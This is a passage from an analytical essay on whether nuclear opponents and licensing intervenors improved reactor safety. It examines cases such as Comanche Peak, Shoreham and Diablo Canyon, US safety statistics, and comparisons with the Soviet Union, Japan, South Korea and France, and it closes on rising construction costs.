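In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), Linda Cohen studied 116 reactors whose owners applied for permits between 1966 and 1974. She reports that the court temporarily stopped construction at Calvert Cliffs, but the ruling had no effect on the plant's design. Elsewhere, intervenors who raised environmental objections got two owners to install cooling towers. These protect fish by reducing the amount of hot water a plant discharges into a river or lake, but they don't make a meltdown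 less likely. At Nine Mile Point in New York, the owner delayed its plant for a year after intervenors produced a study of the area's future electricity needs.

UCS tried to get the same kind of review for reactor safety. At Pilgrim, it argued that the licensing board should evaluate all the safety evidence for itself, even where nobody disputed the staff's findings. McGowan and the other judges refused, saying that the environmental law and the Atomic Energy Act were separate statutes with separate requirements, and that a board's two technical members couldn't redo work that had taken the staff and its advisers many months. So the Pilgrim board had to weigh the environmental evidence itself but could accept the staff's findings on any safety question that nobody had contested. Cohen notes a partial exception to this split. After several years of controversy, the environmental reviews began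 to count the consequences of the worst reactor accidents, which the AEC had previously left out of the public part of licensing.

If the Maryland group hadn't sued, someone else would probably have won the same ruling before long. The law applied to every federal agency, and state governments had been pressing the AEC about hot water from nuclear plants since the late 1960s.

### Comanche Peak

Juanita Ellis knew nothing about reactors when she and five friends in Dallas founded the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE) in December 1973. Texas Utilities was about to build a two-reactor plant at Comanche Peak, southwest of Fort Worth. The company had never built a nuclear plant, and its contractor had built only one.

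Former workers began telling Ellis that some inspectors had to check their own work and others had far more to check than they had time for. They also said that painters who reported odd-looking pipe welds were told their job was to paint. Ellis took sworn statements from everyone who would give one and sent them to the NRC and later to the licensing board, which began hearing complaints about the plant in 1979.

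The NRC already knew about a lot of this, according to an account in D Magazine, a Dallas monthly. Its inspectors had rated the plant's quality control as poor. They knew that 60 percent of the welds on pipes for radioactive water were defective, but concluded that the checks must be working, since somebody had found the bad welds. When the company built the supports for the second reactor 45 degrees out of position and had to break them up with jackhammers, the NRC said this didn't indicate any major problem either. Each judgement was defensible on its own, but Ellis thought the defects together showed that the company wasn't paying attention. The board didn't take her seriously.

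That changed in the summer of 1982, when Mark Walsh called Ellis. He had just quit as an engineer in the group that checked pipe supports, the brackets that hold the pipes carrying coolant to the reactor. Ellis had the board subpoena his former colleague Jack Doyle, who had also resigned. Doyle's bosses had told him to box up everything on his desk and leave, and the box contained drawings of the supports he was worried about. The two men testified that the supports kept the pipes from moving sideways or up and down, but not from sliding lengthwise or twisting. If a pipe came loose in an earthquake or an accident, it could break and drain coolant from the reactor.

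The company answered with a series of engineers who had doctorates and thought the supports were safe. Its design process was unusual in that construction crews improvised when the blueprints didn't fit, draftsmen drew what the crews had built, and the designers then checked whether it met the rules. The NRC's staff told the board that this process could catch and correct errors. In December 1983 the board disagreed, saying that the evidence cast doubt on the quality of the plant's design and that a company shouldn't wait until the end of the design process to look for its mistakes.

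Texas Utilities eventually redesigned and rebuilt 5,342 pipe supports, or 45 percent of the total. The reviews that followed the board's order also led the company to replace 200 weak seals where wiring passed through the walls of the containment buildings. In 1985 it came out that the company had withheld a consultant's critical report on quality control from the board since 1978. NRC headquarters then investigated its own regional office and found that at least one inspector had been harassed and intimidated, and that violations had been downgraded or deleted as a result. The office had also skipped required inspections. In March 1987 headquarters took oversight of the plant away from the regional office and sent in a new team, but the team had only eight inspectors for a site with 8,000 workers.

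This is the best evidence from any American plant for the watchdog account. The knowledge came from employees, but their managers had ignored it and the NRC's staff had defended the company. Walsh and Doyle could have taken their drawings to the NRC on their own, but the office there was deleting violations, and it's hard to believe that going to it would have led to 5,342 new supports. In 1987 the licensing board said that CASE had handled the complex issues better than the company.

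CASE wasn't responsible for every change at Comanche Peak. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led the NRC to require separate sets of control wiring, and the Three Mile Island accident led to new control rooms and better training. Texas Utilities had to make those changes whether or not anyone objected. Rebuilding a support also doesn't prove that the old one would have failed. The board mainly complained that the company couldn't show the calculations behind its designs, which doesn't mean that the designs were dangerous. George Crawford, a physicist at Southern Methodist University, told D Magazine that the changes had turned a completely unsafe plant into one whose safety was "at least" a question mark. Ellis thought it was too late for the plant ever to be safe.

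A year later Ellis settled. *Critical Compromise*, Surratt's 1989 article for the Texas Observer, sets out the terms. CASE dropped its challenge, so Texas Utilities avoided the final licensing hearing, due in August 1988. CASE received $4.5 million, and about 50 whistleblowers shared $5.5 million. Ellis and her lawyer, Billie Garde, took two of the nine seats on the plant's safety oversight committee, for five years or until one year after the second reactor began commercial operation. Garde also began teaching managers how to respond to whistleblowers.

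Ellis gave practical reasons. In July 1988 her own whistleblowers had said that the new plan for the pipe supports looked good, so the only question left to dispute was whether the company would carry it out. That is hard for an intervenor to judge, because it may not learn what inspectors found until weeks or months after the inspection. As a committee member, she would find out much sooner. Her new position resembled the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a few years later.

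Other opponents thought the company had bought her off or worn her out. Betty Brink belonged to Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation, a group that had left the case in 1982. The group asked to rejoin, but the NRC refused, saying the request came too late and raised nothing new. Brink still wanted answers about the storage of spent fuel and about a kind of wiring that the Navy had found could catch fire when damaged and wet. She said the settlement had let such questions go unexamined, because without a hearing nobody could litigate them. Her group had tried to step in, as Ayres and Braithwaite's theory predicts a rival group will, but the rules kept it out.

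### Zimmer, Byron, Diablo Canyon and Shoreham

The case of Zimmer, near Cincinnati, resembles that of Comanche Peak except in how it ended. Zimmer's main owner hired a private detective to look into time-card cheating, and he also reported bad welds. The NRC investigated and at first treated the reports as minor. After the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblowers' group in Washington, took up the case, the NRC investigated again, fined the company and, in November 1982, halted safety-related construction. The plant was 97 percent complete in 1984 when, according to D Magazine, the owners converted it to coal because they couldn't prove its safety and quality. The outsiders may well have kept the NRC from licensing the plant, but they didn't get a better reactor built.

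In January 1984, opponents of the Byron plant in Illinois became the first group to win the refusal of an operating licence. The licensing board turned down Commonwealth Edison because it had no confidence in the quality control of the plant's contractors. NRC inspectors had already criticised the qualifications of the contractors' inspectors, and the company was reinspecting a sample of their work. An appeal board sent the case back in May so that the licensing board could hear the results of the reinspection. The results satisfied the board, which approved the licence that October. The opponents brought closer scrutiny to the reinspection, which was going ahead anyway.

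In September 1981, the same month that protesters were blockading the Diablo Canyon plant in California, a Pacific Gas and Electric engineer discovered a mistake in the company's earthquake calculations for the plant. Its two reactors are mirror images of each other, and the company had used a drawing of the wrong one to work out how part of the first reactor's equipment would respond to an earthquake. The NRC had just granted a licence for low-power operation. It suspended the licence and ordered an independent check of the design, which found more errors for the company to fix. The protesters had been right to worry about earthquakes, but they didn't find this mistake and couldn't have found it from outside the plant, although people sometimes connect it with the protests.

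Intervenors at Diablo Canyon also asked how anyone would evacuate the area if an earthquake had just damaged the roads, a reasonable question that the rules wouldn't let them pursue. The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984) includes an order on the subject. The Commission had barred the question from individual cases in 1981 because it might affect many plants. Its staff then reported that a general rule was unnecessary but that plants in earthquake-prone areas might be worth looking at. In April 1984 the Commission asked the parties for their views, and it later decided that the emergency plan didn't have to allow for such an earthquake.

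Concerns about evacuation also stopped the Shoreham plant, on Long Island. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of every plant. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that no plan could get people out in time, and both the county and New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, refused to take part in one. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant and tested it at low power but never ran it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state to be dismantled. The county had raised a real problem, which local officials were better placed to judge than the NRC, but nobody solved it. Opponents instead eliminated the risk of an accident by stopping the plant, which would almost certainly have run without their opposition.

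### The case against the hearings

*Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1974), by the political scientist Steven Ebbin and the physicist Raphael Kasper, was the first careful study of citizen groups in licensing hearings. Ebbin and Kasper interviewed more than 100 people and sat through 48 days of hearings. They followed the construction permit proceeding for the Midland plant in Michigan, the operating licence proceeding for Vermont Yankee, and the national hearing on core cooling. In his review of the book, the nuclear engineer Dick Duffey says the reports and testimony it describes led to some changes at the plants but mostly made the proceedings longer.

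Ebbin and Kasper thought the hearings had failed. They argued that a contest between lawyers was a poor way to settle engineering questions, and that hearings had become an opportunity for the public to complain. In their view, citizens and their lawyers didn't understand the technology well enough, and even the scientists on their side lacked data. But they also thought the process was heavily weighted against citizens, who had little money, while utilities could pass their legal costs on to customers. They proposed that applicants pay for intervenors, that independent centres assess the plants, and that more national hearings be held on problems that many plants shared. Duffey, who had worked for the AEC and its advisory committee, thought most companies would deplore the first two ideas.

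In 1981 a congressional committee asked the NRC whether hearings were a good way to resolve technical disputes. The NRC replied that opinion was divided on whether they made plants safer. Its General Counsel had reviewed 25 disputed cases and found very few in which the hearing led to a major change in the outcome. In some cases the hearing raised issues that nobody would otherwise have heard, but the board resolved them without changing anything. The most common effect the General Counsel found was on the staff's reasoning, which hearings changed in many places.

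People inside the NRC also complained about wasted time. In one list of proposed reforms, they objected to "repetitive round-robin" questioning, in which each party in turn cross-examined the same witness. They suggested confining each party to the issues it had raised and ending the boards' power to raise issues of their own. In *Proposed Sua Sponte Rule*, B. Paul Cotter (1981) told the commissioners that the panel of board judges he led strongly opposed a proposal to restrict that power. In July 1986 the NRC proposed new rules on which objections boards could admit and how parties could cross-examine witnesses.

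Defenders of the intervenors reply that the rules made them lose. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a law journal article, explains that if a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC could call it generic and deal with it elsewhere. An intervenor could then raise it in a licensing case only by showing that it was especially dangerous at that particular plant. Meanwhile, the staff could approve the plant on the ground that future research would probably solve the problem, and if nobody had objected, the appeal board checked only whether that explanation was plausible. By the operating licence stage, the company had already spent a fortune on the plant, and there was enormous pressure to approve it. It is unfair to conclude from these losses that opponents had nothing useful to say about issues such as core cooling, because licensing boards weren't allowed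 to consider their arguments.

Opponents' influence also depended on money. Cohen cites an estimate that a full intervention against a construction permit cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 1974 a North Carolina group without a lawyer agreed to a faster kind of hearing, not realising that the terms would exclude the journal articles on radiation it had collected. The NRC still declined to ask Congress for the power to fund intervenors in ordinary licensing cases. According to *NRC Declines to Fund Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, the agency doubted that funded groups would contribute much more to safety than unfunded ones, partly because its own staff examined applications so diligently. The Comanche Peak case makes the NRC's argument against funding look weaker.

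Trial-style hearings also have advantages. The AEC chose them in the 1950s, although Congress probably hadn't required them. The NRC, its successor, later explained that the AEC had expected sworn testimony and cross-examination to resolve safety issues more completely and to build public confidence. When the NRC proposed informal hearings, in which intervenors would give their questions to the presiding officer instead of asking witnesses directly, POGO's *Public Comment on NRC Proposal to Limit Public Oversight* objected that the officer could decline to ask them. Formal procedure helped Ellis, because Jack Doyle hadn't thought about what was in his box until he got her subpoena.

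### How often intervention found nothing

People remember Comanche Peak because opponents changed something there. *Workload, Resources and Recommendations* (Cotter, 1981) counted 62 active proceedings before the licensing boards in February 1981, 42 of which could reach a hearing within a year. Half a dozen dramatic cases picked from so many proceedings show what intervention can do, but not how often it does so.

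The best count comes from Cohen. She sorted the issues that well-organised private groups with lawyers raised in construction permit cases, procedural issues included, by how they ended:

| Outcome | Issues |
|---|---|
| The board rejected it, sometimes after extra hearings | 41 |
| The board ruled that it didn't belong in the case | 35 |
| Mixed results on several procedural points | 13 |
| The board called for monitoring or testing | 7 |
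| The parties settled it elsewhere | 4 |
| Minor change, such as an addition to a study | 4 |
| Major change | 4 |

The four major changes were the two cooling towers, the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the delay at Nine Mile Point. None of them altered a reactor's safety equipment. Private individuals and state governments won no major changes when they acted without one of the well-organised groups. All 18 objections about serious accidents ended with a ruling that they didn't belong in the case.

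These figures probably understate how useful intervention was. Cohen noticed that in several cases the company had adjusted its plans, particularly for quality control, before the public hearing, which left the board nothing to decide. She also thought the NRC looked harder at the issues intervenors raised, even when it ruled against them. The table covers construction permits, which companies obtained before there were many welds to inspect, so CASE could not have found bad pipe supports in 1974, when none had been installed.

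Case records can show that some opponents searched for faults and found none. A harder gap to fill is what opponents would have found at plants where nobody was searching. Mark Walsh happened to hear about Juanita Ellis a couple of weeks after he quit. Other plants may have had engineers like him who had nobody to call.

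## Safety records with strong and weak opposition

Unlike licensing files, which cover only the plants where somebody objected, safety statistics cover the whole industry. They can show whether American reactors in general became safer, and whether countries with strong opposition have better safety records than countries with weak opposition. But meltdowns, the accidents people most want to prevent, are too rare to compare statistically.

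### Measuring the risk of a meltdown

If a country has 100 reactors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of melting down in any given year, it has a 67 percent chance of going 40 years without a meltdown. If campaigners had halved each reactor's risk, the chance would be 82 percent. A clean record is the most likely result in both cases, so it's poor evidence that the campaigners achieved anything.

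Engineers therefore estimate the core damage frequency, the chance per reactor-year of serious damage to the fuel, from smaller failures that happen often enough to count. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that all the safeguards against it fail. For example, a plant might lose power from the grid once every 20 years and then depend on two diesel generators that each fail to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, both will fail one time in 2,500, and the plant will lose all power once in 50,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the sequences of failures that end in core damage to get the total.

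The risk depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. If a flood that cuts the grid connection and disables both generators comes once every 1,000 years, the plant is about 50 times as likely to lose all power as it would be if the failures were independent. NRC slides on safety trends report a large fall in the average core damage frequency since the early plant-by-plant studies. But the estimates cover only failures that begin inside the plant, and according to the slides, outside hazards can raise the risk significantly.

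The NRC also reviews past incidents and calculates how close each came to damaging a reactor core. In July 2024 a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the chance that such an event would lead to core damage at four in a million. The NRC counts an event as an accident precursor if the chance is at least one in a million, though the threshold is somewhat higher for some kinds of event.

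Other measures are cruder. A significant event is one with serious implications for safety, such as a shutdown with complications or a damaged fuel rod. A scram is an automatic emergency shutdown, not an accident, and may be the correct response, but a plant with frequent scrams has a lot going wrong. Workers' radiation doses show how carefully managers run the plant but have no direct connection with meltdowns.

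### American reactors since the 1980s

All of the cruder measures improved a great deal:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant events per reactor | almost 2.5 (1985) | 0.1 (2007) |
| Scrams, all reactors | over 500 (1985) | about 50 (2007) |
| Scrams per reactor | 0.64 (1999) | 0.29 (2008) |
| Activations of safety systems per reactor | 0.29 (1999) | 0.14 (2008) |
| Total worker dose per reactor, in person-rem | 791 (1980) | 97 (2007) |

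The figures for 1985 and the matching ones for 2007 are from the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, and the yearly rates from 1999 onward are from its *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*. The worker doses are totals for all workers at a reactor, taken from the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980. Annual report* and Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Reports Lowest Average Occupational Dose Ever For Power Plant Workers* (2008). Some of the high dose in 1980 probably came from safety improvements, because workers had to install them in radioactive parts of the plants.

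About 95 reactors were running in 1985, so 500 scrams was an average of more than five per reactor. The average had fallen below one by 1999, which means most of the improvement happened in those 14 years.

Progress has since levelled off, partly because there isn't much left to improve. Hunter counted 74 accident precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the NRC began counting, but found no overall trend within the decade. Two losses of outside power accounted for about 65 percent of the risk from all 74. Emergency diesel generator failures had become more common, with 16 precursors in three years, matching the record from 1990–1992. In its assessments for 2025, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

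Plants with good scores can still have serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added at least a one-in-1,000 chance of core damage, and years later it still listed the case as the most recent one that serious. Travers (2004), in *FY 2003 Results of the Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors*, conceded that unforeseen events like this could happen despite the NRC's industry-wide indicators. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the owner money had played a large part in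 that decision.

The indicators can also get worse when the plants are no less safe. Scrams increased in 2003, but nine of them happened on one August afternoon when the power grid failed across the Northeast.

### Better operators and stricter neighbours

The indicators improved most after the big demonstrations of 1977 to 1981, as the licensing fights were ending. That is odd timing if protest caused the improvement, but new rules take years to have an effect, so it doesn't rule protest out. However, many of the reactors running in 1985 had only just started up, and new plants usually shut down more often while their operators get to know them, so some of the improvement would have come as the plants aged.

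The Three Mile Island accident is a more important rival cause. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate it, and in October 1979 the commission reported that the fundamental problems were with people, not equipment. The industry and the NRC had concentrated on the worst accidents they could imagine, especially the sudden break of a large pipe, in which automatic equipment must do nearly everything. They had assumed that a plant able to survive a large break could also survive a small one. But a small leak develops slowly, and the operators' actions can determine the outcome.

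Operators at Davis-Besse had faced almost the same valve failure in September 1977 and made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. Luckily, the reactor was at low power. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions, but nobody sent them to Three Mile Island in time. In *Three Mile Island: The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind it but hadn't considered most of them important.

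The Kemeny Commission also thought that nuclear regulations had become so long and complex that they could work against safety. Companies put immense effort into complying with them and came to believe that a plant that complied was safe. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky shared Bernard Cohen's worry about extra equipment and added that new devices can interact dangerously with the rest of the plant.

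The anti-nuclear movement's greatest technical success, the national hearing on core cooling, was mainly about large pipe breaks. Opponents may have strengthened the preoccupation with these breaks that the commission criticised, although the AEC and the manufacturers had already built the licensing system around them. The commission wanted the NRC to set up an office of lawyers who would stay out of the staff's negotiations with companies and make sure that hearings dealt with vital safety issues. It didn't conclude that hearings should have fewer critics.

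Most of the commission's recommendations had little to do with opponents' complaints. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that the scholar Joseph Rees grouped the main ones under management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism, none of which is equipment. If better training and management produced most of the improvement after 1985, the accident improved safety more than the earlier protests did.

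Activists can claim some credit for one set of national rules from this period. Lochbaum (2014), in *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety*, says that the NRC adopted its 1981 fire protection rules largely because of UCS's 1977 petition. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry presumably deserves at least as much credit. Lochbaum also says that nearly four dozen of the reactors operating in 2014 had never met those rules, so the petition may have changed the rules more than the plants. In most of the hundreds of disputes in UCS's files, the group was asking the NRC to enforce existing requirements.

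The utilities responded to Three Mile Island by setting up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Its teams, which include people on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant. But the chief executives learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considered them when setting premiums. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

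In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees calls the change in safety standards after Three Mile Island extraordinary and self-regulation a surprising success. The title refers to nuclear companies' belief that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the business for all of them.

If activism affected the national figures, it most plausibly did so by giving executives a reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A company has good reason to avoid wrecking its own reactor, with or without protesters. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the owner nearly went bankrupt. But this only gives executives a reason to look after their own plants. They would care how other companies ran theirs if they expected an accident anywhere to bring public anger, new rules and licensing delays for the whole industry. Opponents made that reaction more likely by organising the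 anger and taking it into hearings and state legislatures.

Nobody has measured how much this mattered. Journalists and politicians would have reacted to a meltdown even without a movement, and companies that insure one another also have a financial reason to inspect one another. INPO also keeps its reports confidential. When Critical Mass, a group founded by Ralph Nader, sued for copies that INPO had given the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them. INPO feared that plant employees would be less candid if outsiders could read what they said. If it was right, releasing the reports would have made the inspections worse, even though public anger helped to create them.

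### Does profit make owners careless?

A third possible cause is the owners' financial incentives. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states stopped setting electricity prices, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete in wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule.

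Safety improved at the reactors that changed hands, if it changed at all. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the sudden power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also ran more of the time, and other economists found that their output rose by about 10 percentage points. Hausman thinks the two results have the same cause. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money every day it is shut, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers.

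This counts against the idea that companies have to be forced into every safety improvement. It can't explain most of the national improvement, because scrams had already fallen by nearly 90 percent by 2001, the midpoint of the sales. It also isn't a direct test of activism, since both groups of reactors had the same regulator and faced the same national movement.

Hausman doesn't conclude that the market could replace the regulator. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so they wouldn't pay for all the damage their risks could cause. Minor accidents hurt profits mainly because the NRC can keep an unsafe plant shut. An owner about to close a plant for good may also skip repairs that would have paid off if the plant ran longer. If opponents helped keep the NRC strict, they deserve some credit for safety at both groups of plants, though the comparison can't show how much.

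The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that if the American nuclear industry ever had a robust safety culture, it began with the movements against Diablo Canyon and Seabrook, whose members had to master each plant's faults as well as the law. It says the culture declined after a Republican Congress targeted regulation in the 1990s. But the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that significant events had stayed close to zero for more than 25 years, which doesn't fit such a decline. The safety culture may have survived, or event counts may measure it poorly, which is reasonable to suspect after Davis-Besse.

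### Countries that gave opponents little access

Every American reactor faced the same national movement, so the American figures can't show what would have happened without one. Other countries might. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offers a way to sort them. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies by looking at how easily new demands could enter each political system and how well each government could carry out a policy once it had decided on one. He also calculated how far behind schedule each country's power plants were:

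| Country | Access for new demands | Capacity to carry out policy | Average delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Open | Weak | 86 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 56 months |
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 26 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months |

Opponents caused the longest delays in the two countries with weak capacity, whether or not the government was open to them. But Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

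Later researchers thought this scheme left too much out. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* looked at 18 countries before Chernobyl and found that public opinion, conflict among elites and the movement's choice of goals also mattered. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest was enough to change policy.

All of this work is about what happened to nuclear programmes, and a delayed plant isn't necessarily safer. But it suggests a test of the watchdog account. If outsiders find faults that insiders ignore, countries that exclude outsiders should have more uncorrected faults.

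The Soviet Union is the extreme case of weak opposition, because before 1986 its citizens had no legal way to oppose a reactor. The type of reactor at Chernobyl had two dangerous features. Its power could rise as its cooling water boiled away, and inserting the control rods, which are supposed to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. Soviet engineers saw the control rod effect during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other plants that they planned to make changes but didn't make them before the 1986 accident. The KGB had reported shoddy construction at Chernobyl in 1979.

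So people inside the system knew about serious problems, as Mark Walsh and Jack Doyle did at Comanche Peak, but the Soviet insiders had no independent group, court or newspaper to take them to. In 1992 an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its original view of the Chernobyl accident, placing less blame on the operators and more on the reactor's design and the country's weak safety culture.

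This fits the watchdog account, but it also fits many others. Soviet managers had production targets to meet, the nuclear industry had inherited its secrecy from the weapons programme, and the safety inspectorate had little power. The reactor also had no Western-style containment building. American utilities were putting reactors inside such buildings in the 1950s, before there was a movement to demand them. Containment was one of the main reasons Three Mile Island did so little damage outside the plant, and activists can't take credit for it.

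Japan is a more informative case because its opposition could organise and sue, though it nearly always lost. Before 2011 it won two notable rulings, against the Monju and Shika reactors, and higher courts reversed both. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. A single event like this can disable several safeguards at once, so it is dangerous to treat them as independent.

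In 2012 an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the regulators hadn't made TEPCO act. The safety agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the companies knew more about the technology than the officials did. The commission described this as regulatory capture.

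It also found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits. A company that accepts a stricter standard lets its opponents argue that the plant wasn't safe before. The AEC had a similar motive for keeping quiet about the Idaho cooling tests. In both countries, opponents could make an admission damaging but couldn't force one, and for a while the opposition probably made the authorities less honest.

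Politics doesn't fully explain the Fukushima accident, though. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely. It belonged to another utility, which had built it on higher ground.

In November 2012 the South Korean government closed two reactors after discovering that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. In May 2013 the authorities closed two more and kept others from starting because a testing company had faked results for cables that carry signals to safety equipment in an accident. By that October, prosecutors had indicted 100 people. Protesters had forced the government to abandon several proposed sites for nuclear waste, but they had much less influence over how companies built and ran the plants.

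Intervenors might not have caught the forgeries. They succeeded at Comanche Peak because employees came to them, and the cable forgeries also came to light through a tip-off. South Korea had set up a separate nuclear regulator only in 2011, so the scandal may show that scrutiny was improving. The bad parts caused no accident.

### France

France is the hardest country to explain with the watchdog account. A demonstrator died at a protest against the Superphénix reactor in 1977, and opponents also went to court. *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, a comparison of lawsuits in the 1970s, found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France. But as Dorothy Nelkin explained around 1981 in *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, French protesters had no way to affect policy through the courts, political parties or local governments. After Three Mile Island, more than three quarters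 of French people told pollsters that a similar accident could happen in France and that the public wouldn't be told the truth about it, but the nuclear programme went ahead on schedule.

France went on to get about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors and has had no accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, built dozens of similar reactors, which made it easier to apply lessons from one plant to all the others. When a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in December 1999 and disabled some of its safety equipment, the utility reviewed flood protection at every site. It acted on the kind of warning that TEPCO later ignored, even though there was no powerful opposition to force it to.

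France's safety record doesn't show that opponents are unnecessary. It can rule out a very dangerous industry, but it is too short to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. France's modern reactors have run for a little over 2,000 reactor-years. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of having none in that time would be about 82 percent. If they were three times as dangerous, it would still be about 55 percent.

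France's safety record also has flaws. Fuel melted at two older reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980. In 2016 the manufacturer Areva disclosed irregularities in the quality records of about 400 parts from its Le Creusot forge, some dating to the 1960s. French opponents also gained some access over time. From 1981 the government encouraged local information commissions, which brought residents and officials together at nuclear sites, and in 2006 parliament made the safety authority independent. If those bodies improved safety, France is partly an example of outsiders helping without being able to block a plant.

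### Too few countries and too many secrets

A handful of countries is too few to show whether opposition makes nuclear power safer. They differ in reactor design, ownership, wealth, legal system and exposure to earthquakes, any of which could matter more than opposition. Nor does stronger opposition consistently go with fewer accidents. The United States, where opponents have the most access, had a meltdown in 1979, while France's modern reactors have had none. A movement that prevents new plants may also leave a country relying on older ones, so its safety record reflects the age of its reactors as well as the quality of oversight.

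Smaller incidents are common enough to compare between countries, but the comparison is reliable only if companies report them honestly. Suppose one country has 100 incidents a year and reports 90 of them, while another has 200 and reports 60. The second country has twice as many incidents but reports a third fewer. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. An inspector had reported the company in 2000, and officials had told the company his name. In February 2012 South Korea's oldest reactor, Kori 1, lost all power for 12 minutes while it was shut for refuelling. Its managers hid this for a month, until a Busan city councillor heard a rumour and started asking questions.

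The same problem affects comparisons within one country. Benson found that American reactors with longer licensing reviews later had fewer incidents, but his finding depends on which incidents were reported. If contested plants reported more of what went wrong, the safety benefit of a long review was larger than he estimated, and if they learned to report less, it was smaller. A company can't hide a meltdown for long, but there have been too few meltdowns to compare.

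## Why nuclear construction costs rose and how much opposition contributed

In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Bernard Cohen reports that a large American reactor completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million. By 1983 the average for a newly finished plant of that size was ten times higher, at $1.7 billion, and a few that opened in the late 1980s cost as much as $5 billion. Consumer prices rose by a factor of only 2.2 between 1973 and 1983.

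Economists usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if a company could build it in one night and pay no interest. They look separately at lead time, which runs from the start of construction to commercial operation. Both grew enormously in the United States, and people disagree about how much of the growth opposition caused.

### How a late rule raises the cost of a plant

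On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around cables, and set fire to the foam that sealed the gaps. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. One reactor lost its emergency core cooling, though the operators kept the core covered with water by other means. The fire led the NRC to require separate sets of control wiring.

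If a rule like this takes effect when a plant is two-thirds finished, its engineers must find a new route for the cables through rooms already full of pipes and ducts. Workers remove whatever is in the way, sometimes chipping out concrete. Then they reinstall the cables, and inspectors check and record each step.

A change also slows the work around it. A construction supervisor who found a pipe in the way of a valve had traditionally moved it a few inches, but according to Bernard Cohen, this became a serious violation. The supervisor had to ask the engineers at the home office, who ran the change through their computer programs for vibration and earthquakes, and the pipefitters and welders might wait hours for the answer. If an inspector needed extra time on one job, the crew at the next job waited as well. Some builders also installed equipment in anticipation of rules that never came.

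Interest makes all of this much more expensive. Suppose the owner has already spent $1 billion, and the new cables cost $50 million and hold up the plant for a year. At 10 percent interest, the year's delay costs another $100 million, twice as much as the cables. The overnight cost includes the $50 million for the cables but not the $100 million in interest.

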